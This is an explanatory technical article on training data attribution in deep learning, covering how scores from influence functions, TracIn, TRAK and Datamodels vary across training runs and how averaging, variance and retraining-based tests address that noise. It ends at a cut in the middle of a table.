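# Expected scores, variance and noise-aware evaluation in training data attribution

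## What an attribution score is and why it changes between training runs

Training data attribution estimates how a machine learning model's behaviour depends on particular examples in its training data. It usually gives each training example a score for a single output of the model. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set of $n$ examples and returns $n$ scores. The query is the test example, or other output, to be explained. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled or maliciously planted training examples, trace the cause of a model's mistakes, and decide which data to keep.

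In deep learning, an attribution score depends partly on chance, although all of these uses treat it as a property of the training example. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two different models, and one training example can get quite different scores from them.

### The leave-one-out effect

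Most attribution methods try to approximate the result of a simple experiment: remove one training example, train again, and see what happens to the query. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss on an example measures how wrong its output is there. Write $\theta$ for the weights after training on all the data, $\theta_{\setminus j}$ for the weights after training on everything except example $z_j$, and $L(z;\theta)$ for the loss on the query $z$. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, write the leave-one-out effect as

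$$\tau(z_j, z) = L(z;\theta_{\setminus j}) - L(z;\theta).$$

The value is positive if the loss rose when the example was absent, which means the example was helping, and negative if the example was doing harm.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates the idea with a furniture shop. A straight line is fitted to predict a chair's height from its weight, using four chairs: 3 kg and 60 cm, 8.5 kg and 85 cm, 9 kg and 90 cm, and 9.5 kg and 95 cm. The slope is about 5.1 cm per kilogram, or 10 without the 3 kg chair. For a new chair that weighs 10 kg and is 100 cm tall, removing the 3 kg chair changes the prediction from about 95 cm to 100 cm. If the loss is the squared error, the leave-one-out effect of the 3 kg chair is about $0 - 25 = -25$, which means that including it made the prediction worse. Repeating the calculation gives the same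 number, because there is only one best line through a given set of points.

Neural networks lack that guarantee. They have many good solutions, and which one training reaches depends on chance. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's definition of the leave-one-out effect therefore requires the second training run to start from the same random weights as the first. This removes one source of variation but leaves others. Measuring the effect of every example takes $n$ extra training runs, so practical methods estimate it from one or a few trained models.

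### Methods that estimate influence without retraining

The main input to the score is the gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Let $g$ be the gradient for the query and $g_j$ the gradient for training example $z_j$, both computed at the trained weights.

**Influence functions** come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Instead of deleting an example, they calculate what would happen if its share in the training loss changed by a tiny amount, then extrapolate to a change of $-1/n$, which is deletion. The estimated leave-one-out effect is

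$$\tfrac{1}{n}\, g^\top H^{-1} g_j ,$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The inverse $H^{-1}$ accounts for the resistance of the other training examples: an example has more influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrains. The derivation assumes that training has found the exact minimum of a strictly convex loss, a bowl with one bottom. Deep networks break both assumptions, and $H$ may not even have a usable inverse. In practice, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, people substitute a better-behaved approximation of $H$ and add a small constant to its diagonal, known as damping. Signs vary between papers, because some give the effect of adding weight to an example and others the effect of removing it.

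**Grad-Dot** leaves the curvature out and takes the plain product of the two gradients. **Grad-Cos** also divides by their lengths:

$$\text{Grad-Dot} = g_j^\top g, \qquad \text{Grad-Cos} = \frac{g_j^\top g}{\|g_j\|\,\|g\|}.$$

The reasoning is that one more small training step on $z_j$ would lower the query's loss by roughly the step size times $g_j^\top g$. Both measures go back to *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021), which used them to study how hard it is to change a network's output on one input without changing it on another. The paper took gradients of the output rather than the loss because, with noisy labels, the loss gradient points in random directions once training has converged. Attribution researchers still use the gradient of the loss.

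**TracIn** follows a single training run from start to finish. In the ideal version by Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, each training step uses one example, and that example gets the credit for whatever the step did to the query's loss. The credits of all training examples then add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss over the run. Real training uses many examples per step, and nobody wants to replay all of it, so the practical version works from $k$ checkpoints, snapshots of the weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ that engineers save along the way:

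$$\text{TracIn}(z_j,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z_j;w_i)^\top \nabla L(z;w_i),$$

with $\eta_i$ the step size at that stage. This is Grad-Dot summed over checkpoints. It does not estimate the leave-one-out effect, and the two can differ sharply. If the data contain two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, while TracIn still gives credit to both. In a footnote, Pruthi and colleagues remark that the checkpoint version is in a sense better than the ideal one because it ignores the order in which this particular run visited the data, an order that would change in another run.

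**TRAK**, the method of Park and colleagues, treats the network as approximately linear around its trained weights, with the gradient of each example playing the part of its input features. That turns the problem into logistic regression, for which statisticians have had a good leave-one-out formula since the 1980s. Gradients of large networks have millions of entries, so TRAK first multiplies them by a random matrix $P$ that compresses them to a manageable length. For one model the scores for all training examples are

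$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q, \qquad \phi(z) = P^\top\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta).$$

Here $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of the training examples, and $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the right answer on training example $i$. Examples the model already confidently gets right therefore get little weight. The output $f$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$ for the query's correct answer, so a positive score again marks a helpful example. TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues average because the training data cannot, by definition, explain differences that come only from the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

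### Where the randomness comes from

These formulas all take trained weights as input, so anything that changes the weights changes the score. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, distinguish the randomness that designers deliberately add to training from the randomness that comes from software and hardware. The deliberate kind includes the starting weights and the order of the data, which also determines which examples are batched together in a training step. Many training recipes also randomly alter the training images or switch off random parts of the network at each step.

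Even with a fixed seed, hardware can make training runs differ through rounding. Computer arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a parallel sum depends on the order in which the processor combines the parts, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) points out. In double precision, for example, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ twice leaves it unchanged, but adding 2 once increases it. Different chip designs can also return different results for the same computation, according to *Hawkeye* (2026).

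*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) measured these sources separately on image generators, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with real ones. When everything varied, the standard deviation of the FID between training runs was 0.44 points. It was 0.29 when only the starting weights varied, 0.22 when only the data order varied, and 0.34 when only the random noise that this type of model receives at each training step varied. The three variances add up to more than the total variance, so fixing one source removes less variation than its size in isolation suggests. With all three fixed, 24 repeated trainings still produced weights that typically differed by 5–6% of their overall size, purely because of rounding on several processors, but the standard deviation of the FID fell to 0.047. This is only weak evidence that attribution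 scores are stable, because an attribution score concerns one query, while the FID summarises 50,000 images and differences on single images can cancel out.

Tiny disturbances in training can change individual predictions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that pairs of short training runs disagreed on 7.0–7.5% of their predictions when they differed only by a slight change to one starting weight. Removing a training example is also a small disturbance, so even when both runs share a seed, the leave-one-out effect combines what the model learned from the example with the divergence that any small change tends to cause. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that the leave-one-out effect was among the least stable of the measures they compared.

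### Training noise and method noise

A little notation helps to keep the sources apart. Let $S$ be the data used for training, $\xi$ all the random choices in one training run, and $f(S,\xi)$ the resulting model's output on the query. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write

$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi), \qquad F(S) = \mathbb{E}_\xi[f(S,\xi)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon(S,\xi)\mid S] = 0.$$

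$F(S)$ is the average output over all possible training runs on $S$, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between this run's output and that average. The error averages to zero by definition, but it need not be small or have a bell-shaped distribution. Its distribution may also depend on $S$, because adding an example to the data can make the output vary more or less between runs without changing its average.

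The error $\varepsilon$ is training noise. Attribution methods add noise too, and Vary and colleagues write a method's score in the same form, as an expected score plus an error with mean zero. For example, running TRAK twice on the same saved model with different random matrices gives two different sets of scores. Method noise also comes from the choice of checkpoint, including which of several separately trained models supplies it, and from random sampling in approximations of the Hessian. Retraining the model and subtracting losses avoids method noise but includes training noise from both models. If the two runs are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the variances of the two losses.

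The best use of computing time depends on which kind of noise needs to be reduced. Averaging scores over an ensemble of separately trained models reduces method noise, but not noise in the retrained models that serve as the ground truth.

### Two training examples over five runs

Suppose a team computes attribution scores for two training examples, A and B, in each of five training runs. The scores are invented and are given in thousandths of a unit of loss. A positive score means that the example helps.

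| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Example B | 21 | −11 | 5 | 17 | −7 | 5 | 200 | 6.3 |

If the team had only run 1, they would rank B far above A and make sure to keep it, but if they had only run 2, they would conclude that B is harmful and delete it. They could not tell from either run alone that they could just as easily have reached the other conclusion.

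The mean over the five runs is 5 for both examples. Averaging removes the contradiction, but it also makes A and B look interchangeable when they are not.

A and B differ in their variance, which is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from their mean, divided by one less than the number of runs. This is $2/4 = 0.5$ for A and $800/4 = 200$ for B. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the mean, which is about 0.7 for A and 14 for B. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, and it describes how uncertain the mean is. A's mean is almost sixteen standard errors above zero, but B's is less than one above zero, so these five runs do not establish that B helps on average.

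More runs would shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation. If B's mean stayed at 5, the team would need about 32 runs for it to be two standard errors above zero, and about 2,000 to estimate it as precisely as A's mean after five runs. After 2,000 runs, the team would know B's average effect precisely but still have little idea of its effect on the next model they train. The mean and variance also don't describe the shape of the distribution, which can matter. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and found that model performance is frequently not normally distributed, sometimes with a few runs that perform very badly.

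Noise matters more when the real differences between training examples are small. The noise-to-signal ratio captures this by dividing the variance due to randomness by the variance due to real differences in the data. Suppose expected scores across the team's whole training set have a variance of 10. The ratio for a single run is then $0.5/10 = 0.05$ for A and $200/10 = 20$ for B. Averaging five runs divides both ratios by five. Vary and colleagues apply the same ratio to the outputs of retrained models, where the signal is the variation between training subsets. Their median values on three standard tasks ranged from 0.19 to 3.43.

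### Testing scores against retrained models

The most common test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. The evaluator draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, retrains the model on each, and records its output on the query. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is simply the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The evaluator then ranks the subsets twice, by actual output and by predicted output, and computes the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

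$$\text{LDS}(\tau,z) = \rho\Big(\{f(z;\theta(S_m'))\}_{m'=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_{m'}}\tau(z)_i\Big\}_{m'=1}^{m}\Big).$$

A value of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than chance. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each half the size of the full data, and averaged the result over 2,000 queries. They approximated $F(S)$ by training five models per subset and averaging their outputs, so the values used as the standard still contain some training noise.

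### Four responses to the problem

Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging the score over many model states, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) includes such an average in its definition of the effect. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the mean is not enough, and add the variance and a test of whether the effect can be distinguished from the noise. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of trained models. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, measure how easily one could tell runs with the example from runs without it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix every random choice and estimate the example's effect in that one training run.

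## Averaging scores over training runs

If a training example scores 21 in one run and −11 in the next, the obvious remedy is to train many times and average the scores. Karthikeyan and Søgaard argued for this in 2021, and in 2026 Vary and colleagues called averaging over independent instances of an attribution method "common practice".

Karthikeyan and Søgaard start from what people want the scores for. Someone cleaning a dataset needs to find examples that would harm other models, not just the one used to compute the scores. A score that changes completely with the seed can't reliably identify those examples, and removing the top-ranked ones may not change the next model as expected.

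### Why influence depends on the run

The ideal version of TracIn gives a training example all the credit for what its training step did to the query's loss. Karthikeyan and Søgaard object that the change is a joint product of the example and the model's state, meaning its weights at that moment. An image may teach a network a lot early in training and almost nothing later, once the network has picked up the same pattern from other images. They therefore define influence at a given state $W_t$:

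$$I(z_j, z \mid W_t) = L(z; W_t) - L(z; W_{t+1}),$$

where $W_{t+1}$ is the state after one training step on $z_j$. A run passes through only a few of the states that training could reach, so the score from one run is a single draw from a distribution. The quantity they recommend is the expected score,

$$\mathbb{E}_{W_t}\big[I(z_j, z \mid W_t)\big],$$

which weights each state by how likely training is to reach it.

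Influence also depends on the rest of the data. Karthikeyan and Søgaard illustrate this with a classifier whose decision boundary depends on two neighbouring points of the same class. Removing either point hardly moves the boundary, because the other still holds it in place, but removing both changes it completely. Each point therefore has a leave-one-out effect of almost zero, as a duplicated example would, even when training is deterministic and has a single best solution.

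Averaging over seeds does not solve this second problem. If the leave-one-out effect of each point is near zero in every run, its average is near zero too. Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that influence depends on both the model state and the other data, but the runs they average use the same training set and differ only in starting weights and data order.

They reject leave-one-out scores as a gold standard because removing an example changes every model state after its first use, so the final difference in loss contains much more than the example's own contribution. They then argue that averaging leave-one-out scores over runs would recover the expected influence, since the unrelated terms average to zero. The two points also cast doubt on this argument, because TracIn would still give credit to each of them even though their expected leave-one-out effects are about zero. Averaging removes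 the noise from both measures, but the two still measure different things.

An expected score also depends on which training runs go into the average. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that changing the batch size, the number of examples per training step, altered the scores as well. Batch size is chosen rather than drawn at random, so researchers have to decide whether the average should cover different batch sizes. Karthikeyan and Søgaard kept it fixed for simplicity and acknowledge that their sample of model states may be biased as a result.

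An expected score is most clearly useful when nobody can know the random choices in advance. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) give the example of an attacker who plants malicious training data without knowing the victim's seed, and so designs the examples to be influential on average over starting weights and data orders. The average is less obviously right for an engineer who wants to know why one deployed model made one mistake. Karthikeyan and Søgaard themselves write that influence scores should change when the model's prediction changes. Some of the variation in scores between runs then reflects real differences between models, which averaging removes.

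### TracIn as an expected Grad-Dot

TracIn is already a kind of average over checkpoints. Karthikeyan and Søgaard point out that if the influence of $z_j$ at a given state is Grad-Dot, the dot product of the two gradients there, then the checkpoint version of TracIn is an expected Grad-Dot, with the checkpoints as the sample of states. Dividing the step sizes in the TracIn formula by their total turns the sum into a weighted average of Grad-Dot. This scales every score by the same factor, so the ranking of the training examples stays the same. Pruthi and colleagues also describe TracIn as a weighted average, and found that weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results when they used it to find mislabelled photographs.

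Karthikeyan and Søgaard offer a second interpretation, in which each term in TracIn's sum over checkpoints approximates the effect a training step on $z_j$ would have had from that checkpoint, whether or not the run took such a step there. Under this interpretation, the ideal and checkpoint versions of TracIn differ only in which model states they sample.

Even within one run, scores depend on which checkpoints are sampled. When Pruthi and colleagues looked at the mislabelled photographs that TracIn ranked highest at single checkpoints, they found more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th. They suggest that the network learns different classes at different times. All the checkpoints of a run share its starting weights and data order, so adding more of them does not replace training again.

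### How much the scores change between runs

Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured the instability on two small image classification tasks. One used 1,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to distinguish 0s from 1s. The other used about 800 from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, to distinguish A from B. The 200 test images for each task served as the queries, and a simple convolutional network classified 95–100% of them correctly.

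For each query, they computed the scores of all training examples under two models and correlated the two lists. They used four seeds, which make six pairs of models, and averaged the correlations over pairs and queries. They varied the starting weights, the data order and the batch size, one at a time. Besides the methods already described, they tested representer point selection. This method compares the last hidden layer's outputs for the training example and the query, and gives more weight to training examples whose loss is still sensitive to the network's output.

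Leave-one-out scores were almost uncorrelated between runs with different starting weights, with a Pearson correlation of 0.043 on MNIST and 0.008 on CoMNIST. Influence functions did no better, at 0.023 and 0.000. Since users mostly care about the highest-ranked examples, Karthikeyan and Søgaard also measured how much the top-scoring tenth overlapped between two runs. For leave-one-out, the overlap was 18.8% on MNIST and 11.6% on CoMNIST, compared with 10% expected for two random rankings.

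The gradient-based scores were far more stable. With different starting weights, Grad-Cos correlated at 0.955 on MNIST and 0.963 on CoMNIST. TracIn's checkpoint version reached 0.782 and 0.791, against 0.782 and 0.617 for Grad-Dot, so averaging over checkpoints improved stability only on CoMNIST. When only the data order changed, Grad-Dot was more stable than TracIn on MNIST, at 0.933 against 0.849.

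The ideal version of TracIn was much more sensitive to data order, with a correlation of 0.354 on MNIST, because its scores depend on when training uses each example. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider a training set that contains the same image twice. The two copies will rarely fall in the same training step, so ideal TracIn almost certainly gives them scores that differ, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, even though their expected scores are identical. The checkpoint version gives both copies the same score in every run because it ignores when the run used them.

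These tasks are probably a hard case for leave-one-out. The networks make almost no mistakes, so the loss on most queries can't change much, and one image among a thousand similar ones contributes little. Influence functions can also be more stable than this. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which traces the behaviour of models for tabular data back to the synthetic tasks used to train them, reports stability scores across seeds and checkpoints of 0.85 for influence, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. It studies whole training tasks instead of single images, so these scores are not directly comparable with the correlations on MNIST.

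### Comparing two averages of twenty runs

To test whether averaging helps, Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained two sets of 20 models with different starting weights and data orders. They averaged each training example's scores within each set and correlated the two averages. As a baseline, they correlated the scores from 50 pairs of single models.

Averaging helped the gradient-based scores. TracIn's correlation rose from 0.811 to 0.939 on MNIST and from 0.710 to 0.944 on CoMNIST. Leave-one-out's correlation rose from 0.238 to 0.595 on MNIST but stayed near zero on CoMNIST (0.004 to 0.007). Influence functions did not improve on either task.

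The Pearson correlation of 0.595 overstates how reproducible the leave-one-out averages were. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the examples, rose from 0.050 to just 0.130. The two 20-run averages shared only 26% of their top-scoring tenth (the 100 most helpful images), up from 17%. Pearson correlations give a lot of weight to extreme values, so a few examples with unusually large effects probably account for much of the rise in the Pearson figure.

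### How much averaging should help

Karthikeyan and Søgaard do not derive how much improvement to expect, but the calculation is short. Write the score of training example $j$ in run $i$ as $m_j + e_{ij}$, where $m_j$ is the example's expected score and $e_{ij}$ is an error with mean zero. Let $V_m$ be the variance of the expected scores across training examples and $V_e$ the variance of the errors. If the errors in different runs are independent, the scores from two runs have covariance $V_m$, because the expected scores are all they share. Each list of scores has variance $V_m + V_e$, so the correlation between two single runs is

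$$r = \frac{V_m}{V_m + V_e}.$$

Averaging $k$ runs leaves $V_m$ alone and divides the error variance by $k$. The correlation between two independent averages of $k$ runs each is therefore

$$r_k = \frac{V_m}{V_m + V_e/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

where the last step uses $V_e/V_m = (1-r)/r$, which is the noise-to-signal ratio of a single run. Psychologists have used this formula since 1910, under the name Spearman–Brown, to predict how much more reliable an exam becomes when it has more questions.

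The table compares the formula's predictions with the observed correlations. The single-run and observed columns are Pearson correlations from Karthikeyan and Søgaard. The predicted columns, which they did not report, come from putting the single-run values into the formula with $k = 20$.

| Method | MNIST, single runs | MNIST, predicted | MNIST, observed | CoMNIST, single runs | CoMNIST, predicted | CoMNIST, observed |
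|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.238 | 0.86 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.02 | −0.011 |
| TracIn, ideal | 0.411 | 0.93 | 0.667 | 0.241 | 0.86 | 0.820 |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.811 | 0.99 | 0.939 | 0.710 | 0.98 | 0.944 |
| Representer points | 0.896 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.95 | 0.943 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.759 | 0.98 | 0.960 | 0.532 | 0.96 | 0.865 |
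| Grad-Cos | 0.929 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

The predictions are close for representer points and Grad-Cos but too high for most of the other methods. The prediction for leave-one-out on MNIST is much too high, at 0.86 against an actual value of 0.595.

One reason is that the published correlations are averages over 200 queries. The formula rises steeply at low correlations and then levels off, so applying it to an average gives a higher result than applying it to each query and then averaging. Suppose half the queries had a single-run correlation of 0.476 and the other half had zero. The average would be 0.238, as observed. With 20 runs, the first half would rise to 0.95 while the second half stayed at zero, for an average of 0.47. Differences between queries can therefore make the observed average lower than the formula predicts, but never higher, which fits the table apart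 from rounding.

The baseline of 0.238 also looks suspiciously high. The leave-one-out correlation on MNIST was 0.043 when only the starting weights varied and 0.112 when only the data order varied. Varying both should lower the correlation further, yet the baseline is higher than either. Both experiments used few models, and a few extreme scores can change a Pearson correlation substantially. Starting from 0.043 or 0.112, the formula predicts 0.47 or 0.72 for averages of 20 runs, and the observed 0.595 lies between them. The observed value is also subject to chance, because it comes from a single comparison between two sets of models that all 200 queries share.

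Runs may also differ in how noisy they are. Averaging pairwise correlations gives every pair of models the same weight, but a model whose scores are a hundred times larger than the rest will dominate an average of raw scores. This could explain why influence functions did not improve with averaging. The method multiplies by the inverse of the Hessian, and in a deep network some of the Hessian's curvatures are zero or negative. In some runs, adding the damping constant can leave one of them very close to zero, which makes its inverse enormous. Karthikeyan and Søgaard used the exact inverse and saw scores change a lot after small changes in damping.

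If the errors have no finite variance, the formula doesn't apply. For example, the average of 20 draws from a Cauchy distribution has the same spread as a single draw. Whether influence scores on MNIST behave like this is unknown, because Karthikeyan and Søgaard do not publish the distribution of the scores.

The same algebra works well under better conditions. Vary and colleagues used it to forecast, from a few members of a large ensemble, how closely the full ensemble's predictions would match retrained models. On image and text tasks, forecasts from two members were generally within 0.008 of the measured correlation, although the noisiest method, TRAK with one model per member, needed five members on the image task. The methods they tested included EK-FAC, a version of influence functions that replaces the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvatures.

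### How many runs an average needs

Solving the formula for $k$ gives the number of runs needed for a target correlation $R$ between two averages:

$$k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}.$$

Reaching $R = 0.9$ takes $9(1-r)/r$ runs. With the published baselines for leave-one-out, that is about 29 runs on MNIST, where $r = 0.238$, and about 2,240 on CoMNIST, where $r = 0.004$. Neither number appears in the paper by Karthikeyan and Søgaard, and both are probably too low, because averaging helped less in practice than the formula predicts. Starting instead from the correlation of 0.595 observed with 20 runs on MNIST gives about 120 runs. For CoMNIST, a correlation of 0.004 is hard to tell apart from zero, and if the true value is zero, no number of runs is enough.

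For leave-one-out, each of these runs requires retraining the network for every example, which means about 1,000 networks on MNIST. The 29 runs would therefore require training about 29,000 networks, and the 2,240 runs on CoMNIST about 1.8 million, even though the networks and datasets are tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the general rule that the number of models needed to estimate one example's leave-one-out effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many models. A gradient-based score needs only one trained network per run to score all the training examples, and its $r$ is much higher before any averaging. On MNIST, the formula implies that three runs would be enough for TracIn.

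### A reproducible score can still be wrong

TracIn and Grad-Cos take little compute to stabilise, but this is an advantage only if their average scores measure influence well. Averaging over more runs brings a method's scores closer to their expected values, which doesn't help if those values are a poor measure of influence. For example, a method that ranked training images by brightness would give the same ranking in every run, with a correlation of exactly 1 between runs, but would not measure influence.

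*From Behavior to Provenance* also distinguishes reproducibility from agreement. Influence functions and TracIn can each give consistent results across seeds but identify different training tasks as important, because they define influence differently.

Since Karthikeyan and Søgaard had rejected leave-one-out as a standard of accuracy, they used a test based on data poisoning instead. They added a small visual trigger to 100 of the MNIST training images of 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that a network would learn to classify any 0 with the trigger as a 1. They put the same trigger on 100 test images. The poisoned training images cause the network's answers on these test images, so a good attribution method should score them well above clean training images. They did the same with the letters in CoMNIST, and averaged the scores over 20 models.

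On MNIST, all the expected scores picked out the poisoned images. On CoMNIST, only those from Grad-Cos and the two versions of TracIn did. Karthikeyan and Søgaard show how much single-model scores vary by adding error bars to the results chart that run from the lowest to the highest result among the 20 individual models.

This is useful evidence about accuracy because the experimenters know the right answer, but the test is easy. The chart compares the average score of the poisoned images with the averages for clean images of each class, so a method can pass even if its scores for individual images are unreliable. An artificial trigger is also a much stronger and more uniform signal than most of what a network learns from ordinary data.

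Karthikeyan and Søgaard's paper is inconsistent about how well Grad-Cos detected poison. In one caption, they write that the most stable methods (representer points, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos) performed worst, and in the introduction they list Grad-Cos among the methods that failed on one dataset. But in the results section and the chart's caption, they count it among the methods that succeeded on CoMNIST. If the results section is right, Grad-Cos was one of the most stable methods and also passed both tests. Only representer points and Grad-Dot would then be both stable and poor at detecting poison, and two methods are too few to show that stability and accuracy conflict.

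Other evidence also counts against trusting Grad-Cos for its stability. On a small MNIST task, Nguyen and colleagues found that its scores were clearly distinguishable from noise even though the true leave-one-out effects were not, and they warn against methods that are "unreasonably stable" in this way. None of the methods they tested had mean scores that correlated with the mean leave-one-out effect. Averaging alone therefore did not make the scores agree with retraining, but this doesn't prove that the methods are useless, because noise left in the leave-one-out averages would weaken any correlation.

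### No error bars for individual scores

Comparing two averages gives one number per method and dataset. That number measures how well a whole list of scores reproduces, but a user usually wants to know about particular examples. In the invented data for examples A and B, averaging 20 runs instead of five would leave A with a standard error of about 0.16 and B with one of about 3.2, if their variances stayed the same. Both means would still be about 5. A and B could be next to each other in a list that correlates at 0.94 with its replication, and the correlation would not show that B's score is much less certain.

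Karthikeyan and Søgaard report no standard deviation or standard error for any individual score. The error bars in the poisoning test show the range of a group average across models, not the variation in individual scores. Anyone who averages a score over 20 trained models already has the 20 values needed to calculate the standard error of that average. Nguyen and colleagues object that the expected score is not enough without the variance.

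## Scores that are averages by definition

Karthikeyan and Søgaard begin with a score for one trained model and then average it over many models. Other methods estimate a quantity that is itself an average. Depending on the method, the average is over seeds, random parts of the training data, or small changes to the weights of one trained model. Two such averages can therefore rank the same training examples differently even when neither contains any noise.

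### Influence as a change in accuracy

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, wanted to know whether image classifiers benefit from memorising unusual training images. They defined the influence of a training example $z_j$ on a query with input $x$ and correct label $y$ as

$$\text{infl}(z_j) = \Pr_\xi[h_S(x)=y] - \Pr_\xi[h_{S\setminus j}(x)=y],$$

where $h_S$ is the classifier that comes out of a training run on $S$, and the probability is over the run's random choices $\xi$. An influence of 0.2 means that including the example raises the share of runs that get the query right by 20 percentage points.

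As with any leave-one-out effect, estimating this directly takes separate models for each training example: about 5 million in total for 50,000 examples and a standard error of 0.1. Feldman and Zhang therefore changed the target to the average influence within random subsets of the data. They trained $t$ models, each on its own subset $S_k$ of $m$ examples, and for every training example subtracted one success rate from another:

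$$\widehat{\text{infl}}_m(z_j) = \Pr_k[h_k(x)=y \mid z_j\in S_k] - \Pr_k[h_k(x)=y \mid z_j\notin S_k].$$

Every model contributes to the estimate for every example, so the number of models needed no longer grows with $n$. Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a subset containing 70% of the data. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet.

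Each model had its own subset and its own seed, and both add to the error. Apart from a negligible term, the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}, \qquad p=\min(m/n,\,1-m/n).$$

With $p=0.3$, this puts the typical error below 0.035 for 4,000 models and below 0.049 for 2,000. The true errors should be at most about half these bounds, because the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome never exceeds 1/4.

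Small errors still matter when picking the largest of several million estimates, because the largest estimates tend to have positive errors. To check this, Feldman and Zhang ran the procedure twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 models each time. They looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image with an estimated influence of at least 0.15, and found 1,095 pairs the first time and 1,062 the second. About 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

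They also trained 100 times with the training images in the selected pairs and 100 times without them. Removing the images lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. This is good evidence that the selected images mattered as a group, but it does not test their individual scores.

The definition does not account for confidence, so an example has zero influence if it raises the model's confidence in every run but changes no answers. The estimator also measures an example's effect on a dataset 30% smaller than the real one, and this difference in size can change the result considerably when the data contain near-duplicates.

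### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, also trained on random subsets, but fitted a regression to the results. For one query, a linear datamodel predicts the output after training on a subset $S'$ as

$$\hat f(S') = b + \sum_{j:\,z_j\in S'} a_j,$$

and the coefficient $a_j$ is the attribution score of $z_j$. The output is the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class, so changes in confidence count. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. The penalty matters a great deal: without it, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 trained networks predicted new subsets worse than a penalised one fitted to 10,000.

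Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a half-size subset of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This would take about a week at their rate of 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight processors. They trained another 1.5 million on 10% subsets. They used the same networks for all queries.

Each output in the regression contains training noise, and the fit averages over it, so the target is $F(S)$, the mean output over runs on $S$. Even a perfect predictor of $F(S)$ would miss individual outputs by the training noise $\varepsilon$, so Ilyas and colleagues plotted the resulting minimum error beside the error of their datamodels. They also trained 100 networks on each of a set of new subsets and found a correlation above 0.99 between the average outputs and the predictions. Pooling queries of very different difficulty raises that figure, but the relationship also held for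 the individual queries they plotted.

Ilyas and colleagues state that datamodels describe "model classes, not specific models". For example, they estimate that for a fifth of CIFAR-10's test images, removing fewer than 40 chosen training images is enough to make networks misclassify the image. They count an image as misclassified when its average margin across retrained networks falls below zero, so some of those networks may still classify it correctly.

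### Subsets and seeds can disagree

Suppose a training set contains two identical images, C and C′, and a different image, D. The invented figures below give the share of training runs that classify a query correctly, depending on which of these images are in the data.

| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Neither C nor C′ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C, C′ or both | 0.8 | 0.9 |

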